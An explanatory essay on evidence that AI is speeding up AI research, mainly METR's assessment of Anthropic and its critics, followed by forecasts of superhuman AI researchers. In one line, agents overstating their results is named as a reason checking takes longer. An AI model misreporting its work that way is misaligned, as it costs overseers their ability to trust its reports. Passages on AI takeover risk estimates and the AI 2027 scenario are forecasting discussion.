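The next year of OpenAI's pretraining loss should help show whether the recent burst came from a backlog of saved-up work. At the new rate, loss would fall by about another 0.16 in twelve months. If the burst was a backlog, the rate should drop back towards its average since GPT-3.5, which is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year with the stall and burst included. A backlog would be a poor explanation for a continued rapid fall. A slowdown would be weaker evidence for a backlog, because some of any text is impossible to predict, and loss gets harder to reduce as a model approaches that limit.

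## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A company's models can improve faster because it hired more people, bought more chips, found a better training method or let AI do some of the research. Only the last would be the loop that Good described. A steeper line on a chart doesn't show which of these caused it, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. People tend to confuse four quantities in that evidence: how much code AI writes, how much it speeds up a task, how much more research gets done, and how much faster the models improve.

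AI's contribution to code is the easiest to measure. besthub.dev's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software. That share is a poor guide to research output. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, have written nearly all machine code for decades, but people don't generally regard them as doing the programmer's job.

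Speed on a task is closer to what matters, but people spend some of the time they save on low-value work. In METR's (2026) survey of engineers and researchers, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff have used AI to build web pages for monitoring their experiments and to redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check, work they would never have done by hand.

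The amount of research done is the hardest to define. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a strict test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI gives a fourfold labour uplift if a company would be just as happy with no AI and staff who worked four times as fast, including when thinking and in meetings. That is a bigger gain than having four times as many staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Even a fourfold uplift wouldn't make models improve four times as fast, since progress also depends on chips.

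### From lines of code to better models

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to get from the first quantity to the third. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, research output then rises by a factor of

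M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that once went on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for the rest of a researcher's work. If it is a poor substitute, extra code adds less to research, and researchers would have moved their time out of coding. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. That freed time nearly offsets the lower value of the extra code.

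The weak point is that code written with AI may be longer than it needs to be. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, people wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they had AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to a similar degree, the real increase is closer to 4.4-fold and the uplift is about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

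Two more steps lead from research output to better models. Greenblatt's rough formula for progress in software (better algorithms and training methods) is

progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

so a 2.8-fold labour uplift on the same chips speeds up software progress about 1.8 times. Software is also only part of what makes a new model better, because developers spend more computing on training each year as well. If software accounts for between half and two-thirds of the improvement, models improve 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for the three quarters for which Kwa gives Anthropic's code output.

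| Quarter | Code per contributor | Labour uplift | Software progress | Model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4–1.5 |

So an eightfold increase in code makes the models improve at most 50% faster. The table leaves out AI's help with tasks other than coding. If AI also made those tasks 1.3 times faster, Kwa's uplift figure for the second quarter would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

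### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR instead started with how fast the models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models.

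Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

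METR guessed that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. At 80%, AI would supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the pace, and Anthropic without AI would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. The table above also suggests this, since AI's contribution through coding would have sped up model improvement by only 10% to 20% in the last quarter of 2025, far less than a doubling.

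Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since explaining why a lab is speeding up would help others do the same. As a result, the public can examine the benchmark trend but has to take the causal claim on trust.

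There are reasons to place some trust in METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR also volunteered unflattering facts about the exercise. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

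METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on risk, sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too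 high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether a company is above or below 2.

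### How a doubling could require ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of improvement, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two, because progress also depends on other things. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by working backward from models to code. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

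Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software has to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year. Effective compute then grew ninefold a year, and doubling the pace means growing 81-fold, or four triplings instead of two. Training compute still supplies one tripling, so algorithms must supply three, which means software progress has to go three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two triplings for every one from training compute, software progress has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the range at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

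Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress depends on the square root of each. If the growth of experiment compute doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in software progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so its research effort has to grow twice as fast to sustain that pace. At the low end of Cotra's range, software progress has doubled and the uplift starts at 4. If staff and chips had to triple each year to sustain the old pace, effort now has to grow ninefold a year. Hiring and chip purchases still supply one tripling, and AI has to supply the other. Since effort depends only on the square root of labour, AI's uplift has to grow ninefold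 a year to supply that tripling, which takes it from 4 to 10 in five months. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed today is about 10, but calls that figure very uncertain. On this argument, a constant uplift of any size would speed up progress only temporarily, and the pace would then fall back.

The squaring step affects the result most. The table shows the uplift for different weights on labour in research, before any allowance for harder ideas. The weight of one-third corresponds to the estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model, and the weight of 0.55 is Greenblatt's.

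| Weight of labour | Software 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

Cotra found it striking that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, close to the calculated 10. This agreement only weakly supports either number. Kwa cites a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff with a median of 4. The models have improved since then, but a true rise from 4 to 12 in about seven months would be extraordinary. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on an earlier staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

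People's answers also depend on how they interpret the question. A researcher who finishes a script in five minutes instead of an hour might honestly report an uplift of 12, even if the rest of the working day went no faster, whereas Greenblatt's test would count the whole day.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the simplest rival explanation, that Anthropic built one unusually good model, cannot account for the faster pace, because the scores of unreleased models keep climbing along the steeper line. The public releases alone could also fit a single step up with the larger Mythos models and no other change of pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

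This objection doesn't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope, which dprkay found fits the data well. dprkay adds that if a better model helps researchers, its effects should appear only after they have learned to use it and a new model has finished training. If the slope is allowed to change ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, the later pace is 1.69 times the earlier one. The critic tentatively concludes that METR is right about a doubling today, but that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. This fits the rising figures in the table of code output better than a constant 1.9 times since October 2025. Anthropic was also hiring, and of the eleven researchers METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another as one of the two biggest.

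nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did would remove most of AI's role. It's hard to refute from the outside, since a late arrival of that kind also produces a steeper straight line. The two accounts make different predictions about the future. A catch-up ends when the new method has been scaled up, while AI assistance should grow as the assistants improve. METR may have seen evidence that separates them, but any such evidence is in the part that Anthropic redacted.

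The most interesting objection is that Anthropic may have responded to AI's boost to researcher productivity by adding compute for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. If each researcher can set up many more experiments, the chips to run them become more valuable, and a sensible company buys more or takes them from other uses. Tadepalli (2026) applies Greenblatt's formula to this case in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies experiment compute by K, labour contributes 55% of the resulting speed-up and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in that proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

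METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments. Its interviews support Tadepalli on this point. One Anthropic researcher said the team was no longer limited by code, only by ideas and compute. Another said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that extra computing power doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more of it, which he concedes is probably false. If the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, the company would buy much less and AI's share would be back at 80%. The share also depends on how the gain is credited. If the extra chips were only worth having because AI could keep them busy, one can argue for crediting the whole gain to AI or for dividing it between AI and the chips. METR may have credited it all to AI.

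The point matters more for Cotra's calculation than for METR's, because the squaring step is valid only if experiment compute stays on its old path. If compute rose in proportion to AI's help, doubling or tripling the speed of software progress would require only a twofold or threefold labour uplift, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and the tenfold figure would be much too high. Outsiders may eventually be able to check this, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs.

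### Tests that compare work with and without AI

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without AI, which benchmarks and interviews can't. METR ran one in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked on real issues in their projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They took about 20% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

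The first result is out of date as evidence about today's tools. The developers used models of the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some had little practice with AI. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, contrasts the trial with the rapid benchmark gains of the same period and argues that one has to look at what each measurement rewards. A benchmark typically gives full marks to code that passes its tests, while the maintainer of a real project may reject working code because it is badly organised. The second result is much less dated. The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, not just its size, and a stronger model doesn't by itself make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without it.

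METR tried to repeat the trial, but by 2026 developers were so unwilling to work without AI that the experiment could not measure the effect, according to Kwa. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become useful. It also makes AI look less helpful in the trial than it is, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to drop out.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way round the problem, which is to give everyone AI but randomly assign the model. In a pilot, participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model some further training) run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence than a survey would give that newer models help researchers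 more, and the two models came out only about four months apart. But the pilot tested only one task, and its results were unusually easy to measure because anybody can time a script. The comparison also can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

People worked alongside the models in this pilot, and there is less evidence about what AI achieves alone. besthub.dev reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of open-ended engineering tasks. Anthropic was more cautious about research. In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a document on a model's abilities and risks), it described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", in a passage that Kwa quotes. It also put AI's effect well short of a lasting doubling in the pace of progress. Neither the figure nor the passage comes from a controlled test,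 and both rely on Anthropic's account of its own models.

### Why a poor researcher can be a good assistant

In METR's pilot, a newer model nearly halved the time people needed for an optimisation task, compared with an older model. METR also found that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training. These findings are consistent because a person in the pilot decided what to try next and noticed when something had gone wrong.

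The value of an unreliable assistant depends on how quickly someone can check its work. Suppose a piece of research takes 40 hours by hand, and an agent gets it right one time in four. If a researcher can check each attempt in two hours, a success takes eight hours of checking on average, and the work goes five times as fast. If each check takes ten hours, a success takes 40 hours and the same agent saves no time. Checking takes longer when an agent overstates its results, but it is quick when the result is a script that anybody can time.

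Much of the work in a frontier lab can be checked fairly quickly, such as making training runs faster, fixing bugs and building the problems that models practise on. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate also consist of well-specified tasks. AI could therefore be speeding up the parts of research it is good at, and so improving the abilities that benchmarks measure best, even if it cannot produce the next important idea.

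Research judgement is much harder to check. Inventing a training method requires guessing which question is worth asking, and even good researchers guess wrong most of the time.

A doubled pace is easy to reconcile with assistants that still need direction if AI multiplies researchers' work by two or three. A multiplier of ten is harder to reconcile with them, because the remaining human work limits the gain, so AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work. Models that still need human help with the most important parts of training seem unlikely to have taken over that much. A tenfold gain could still be possible if quantity makes up for quality. A team that used to argue for a week about which of ten ideas to test can now test all ten, so it needs less judgement to get the same result, as long as it has enough chips to run them all.

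## How AI progress is forecast and how far ahead forecasts hold

If AI has already doubled the pace of progress at one company, the date when it could do the research alone matters a great deal. Forecasters usually estimate that date by extending a trend, running a growth model, comparing AI with earlier technologies or polling people who follow the field.

### Ways of arriving at a date

Forecasting an event by extending a trend requires a measure, a growth rate and a threshold that stands for the event. The threshold is often the weakest part. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The group used to extend METR's time horizon until it reached a length that seemed to match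 this ability. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut that length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. By August the group conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation.

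Forecasts can also mislead because of what they measure. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, and proposes a list of everything AI research involves so that people can see what a rising score leaves out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis go further and call it "misguided" to predict future AI from METR's graph at all, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

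In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group switched to a measure with a clearer threshold, the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the gain, u − 1, doubles every d months. The wait until the uplift reaches a level U is then

d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder would arrive in May 2028. But a METR study had found an uplift of no more than 1.2, which METR thought too low, and Anthropic's staff reported 4. The staff surveys also suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The table shows how the date changes with these inputs and with a doubling time of 7 months.

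| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

The dates span three years, although every cell assumes the same exponential and the same threshold.

A growth model forecasts progress from its causes, such as spending, chips and better algorithms, instead of extending a trend line. It can also account for AI speeding up research. It fails if one of its inputs is wrong or if it omits something important. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built an influential model that compared the computing needed for advanced AI with the computing done by brains and by evolution, and Tom Davidson later extended the approach. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the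 blogger Scott Alexander, who found that both had come close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But they had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies efficiency by less than 4 and the real rate by 243. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a single paper about one image-recognition task.

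People who compare AI with earlier technologies assume that it belongs in the same class as, say, electricity or the internet. The comparison can help predict how fast offices and factories will adopt AI. It's much less useful for predicting when something will be invented, and nothing in the history of electricity corresponds to a machine that does research on its own successor. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has asked its members how AI will rank among past technologies. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports that the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely ranking rose from 38% to 53% in about a year. Among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, the most common choice moved from technology of the decade to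 technology of the century.

Polls fail when everyone makes the same mistake, because the errors don't cancel out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. A median date doesn't show how much experts disagree or how unsure each of them is.

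LEAP's 2026 survey put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. That date depends on LEAP's definition of AGI. As Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be graded, LEAP requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" but did not define the term. LEAP's panel answered in April and May, before that year's summer and autumn results in mathematics and before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

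### Six roads to 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) introduced a new growth model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model did, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point.

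METR's report on Anthropic contradicted this expectation. Its estimates of the company's pace and of AI's part in it imply that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this with their forecasts from less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

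They then used several separate methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. An SAR has arrived, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste | Recent pace continues, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend labour uplift | Staff reports are accurate and uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
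| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | The mix of automated tasks keeps shifting as it has | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | Each point adds a larger factor than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software can sustain an explosion by itself | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulations that match METR's estimate are right | February 2027 (median) |

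Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The extrapolation of taste best explains why the group changed its mind. It projects the past year's pace forward, with no feedback from AI to research, and still reaches the threshold in 2027. Any further speed-up from automation would bring the date forward.

The extrapolation of automation levels starts from a graph that Anthropic published. Basu (2026) reports in *AI's great divergence* that Claude led fewer than 1% of the company's AI research tasks in February and more than a quarter by August, with humans supervising. That share rose more than twenty-five-fold in six months. It can't do so again without passing 100%, so its growth has to slow, and the forecaster has to guess at what point.

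The group ran the AI Futures Model as before and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those, an SAR arrives by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May moved that date later. Filtering like this is a standard way to learn from a surprise, but it discards more than 96% of the model's futures and relies on the rest. If the model leaves out the real cause of the speed-up, the remaining simulations reach 1.7 for the wrong reasons and may be badly wrong about what follows. The group looked into why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, and it warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

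All the authors now think that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down much. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

Most of the methods agree on a date, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the staff reports, the automation graph and the benchmark scores behind METR's estimate all come from Anthropic and cover much the same months. If that company's year was unusual, several of the methods would be wrong for the same reason.

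### What one doubling can support

Cotra reached an even earlier date by a simpler argument. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Suppose the pace of AI progress has just doubled over one year. If the pace then stays constant, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again over that year, the total will be 2.9 years' worth. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, progress will become infinite by the end of the year. All three scenarios start from the same doubling, so the data so far don't show which will happen.

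Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, also sees a real chance of superintelligence within a year. He put it at about one in three if developers don't slow down, in an interview on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He put the risk that AI takes over within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. These are personal judgements, which he gave as a private citizen. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as possible, without specifying a timeframe. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his advice on the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop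 that right now."

Sceptics object first to the evidence. Outsiders have about a year of scores and a causal judgement that they cannot check because of Anthropic's redactions. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations".

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) retreated from his earlier explainer, which had largely endorsed METR's findings. His main argument is that even a complete account of how AI speeds up AI research would not cover the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts at everything. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think it needs data from outside the lab, such as records of how experts handle work that no computer can grade. METR's report did not address this, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

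He also disputed the large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. Under Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold uplift multiplies research output by 2.9, and losing 91% of experiment compute would divide output by the same factor. So if the uplift is real, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that compute, or by a similar calculation firing 98% of its researchers, to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts that anyone there would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that frontier AI was worth 30% of a team's compute or 40% of its headcount, which implies an uplift of about 1.3.

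This is a clever test because people exaggerate a multiple more easily than a sacrifice. But the OpenAI question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already added. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. He also points out that Google's newest models have caught up with its rivals' public ones, although its research seems less automated than Anthropic's. That would be surprising if automated research already determined which company led.

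*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation for September gives tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models manage in the company's real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as those Google's models manage (about 9 minutes). Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, but that could hardly explain a factor of a hundred.

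A constant gap would delay the forecast dates without changing the trend. Closing a factor of 133 takes about seven doublings, or 28 months if horizons double every four months. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts imply, which is worse for the forecasters. Four months is a short period, though, and he can't compare Anthropic, which hasn't published equivalent data. He calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace.

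Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10% to 20% chance over three years that better software alone, with chips and data roughly fixed, would compress about ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% in the same discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but by the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

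The forecasts look less contradictory side by side, because they describe different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
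| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by LEAP's definition | Median 2050 |

Mowshowitz's figure comes from *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's date comes from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The first and last rows could both be right if AI did all of AI research next year and then took two decades to learn other kinds of work. Few people expect this, but it's close to the possibility that Tadepalli says nobody has ruled out.

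### The record so far

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions to grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as about an 80th-percentile fast scenario, centred on the year Kokotajlo thought most likely; it was never offered as a median forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. At that rate, ten months of progress in the scenario would take more than fifteen months in reality. With more data, they raised the figure to 75% in July 2026, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

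The 65% grade is an average over categories of prediction, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. The grade for coding time horizons depends on the curve used, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the published curve and 104% as fast as a typical run of the model behind it.

In February the authors had also judged AI's speed-up of research to be behind schedule. In November they judged it five months ahead of schedule, while most other quantities were still behind. Part of this change may be real, and part may come from switching sources, because the February grade used their own estimates and the November grade used METR's.

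Other forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, had made forecasts for LEAP. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored his own and others' forecasts against what happened over the previous eighteen months. The table combines his results with some of the grades for *AI 2027*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
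|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | 88% (survey of forecasters) | 81% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | October 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
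| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, yet AI scores on FrontierMath passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. Superforecasters and the public did worse than AI experts. However, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none.

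The biggest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that included a question on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which a foundation offers a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054. In November 2025, the median expert in a study by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. AI solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The 60% forecast allowed for a solution that early, but spread evenly over fifteen years, it amounts to only about 4% a year. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

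The leaders of AI companies erred the other way, though Todd thinks only slightly. His rule is that what they promise within six months arrives in six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. Only one of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

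The site grades the most publicized predictions, so it over-represents reckless ones. It also counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. Amodei's forecast fits Todd's rule fairly well, at least inside his own company, where Claude was writing more than 80% of new code by May 2026. Hinton's doesn't fit it at all, since hospitals still employ radiologists five years after his deadline.

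Forecasters outside the AI companies have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests. They expected it to have little effect on the economy, and it has had little. Forecasting is hard even for a publication that grades itself strictly. The *State of AI Report* counted two of the ten predictions in its 2025 edition as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, according to Lee.

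### Predicting a mind better than one's own

A singularity in Vinge's sense would make forecasting fail more seriously than any of these, because in his view we can't forecast a world run by greater minds at all. To predict exactly what a better chess player will do, you have to find the player's moves yourself. If you could do that reliably, you would play at least as well as the other player. So a lesser mind can't reliably predict the choices of a greater one.

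This is sound as far as it goes, but a person who can't predict a chess master's moves can still predict the master's victory. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect an average score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. An 800-point lead gives 0.99. A spectator who barely knows the rules can look up the two ratings and forecast the result with confidence, and can do so because the master is good at finding moves that the spectator would miss.

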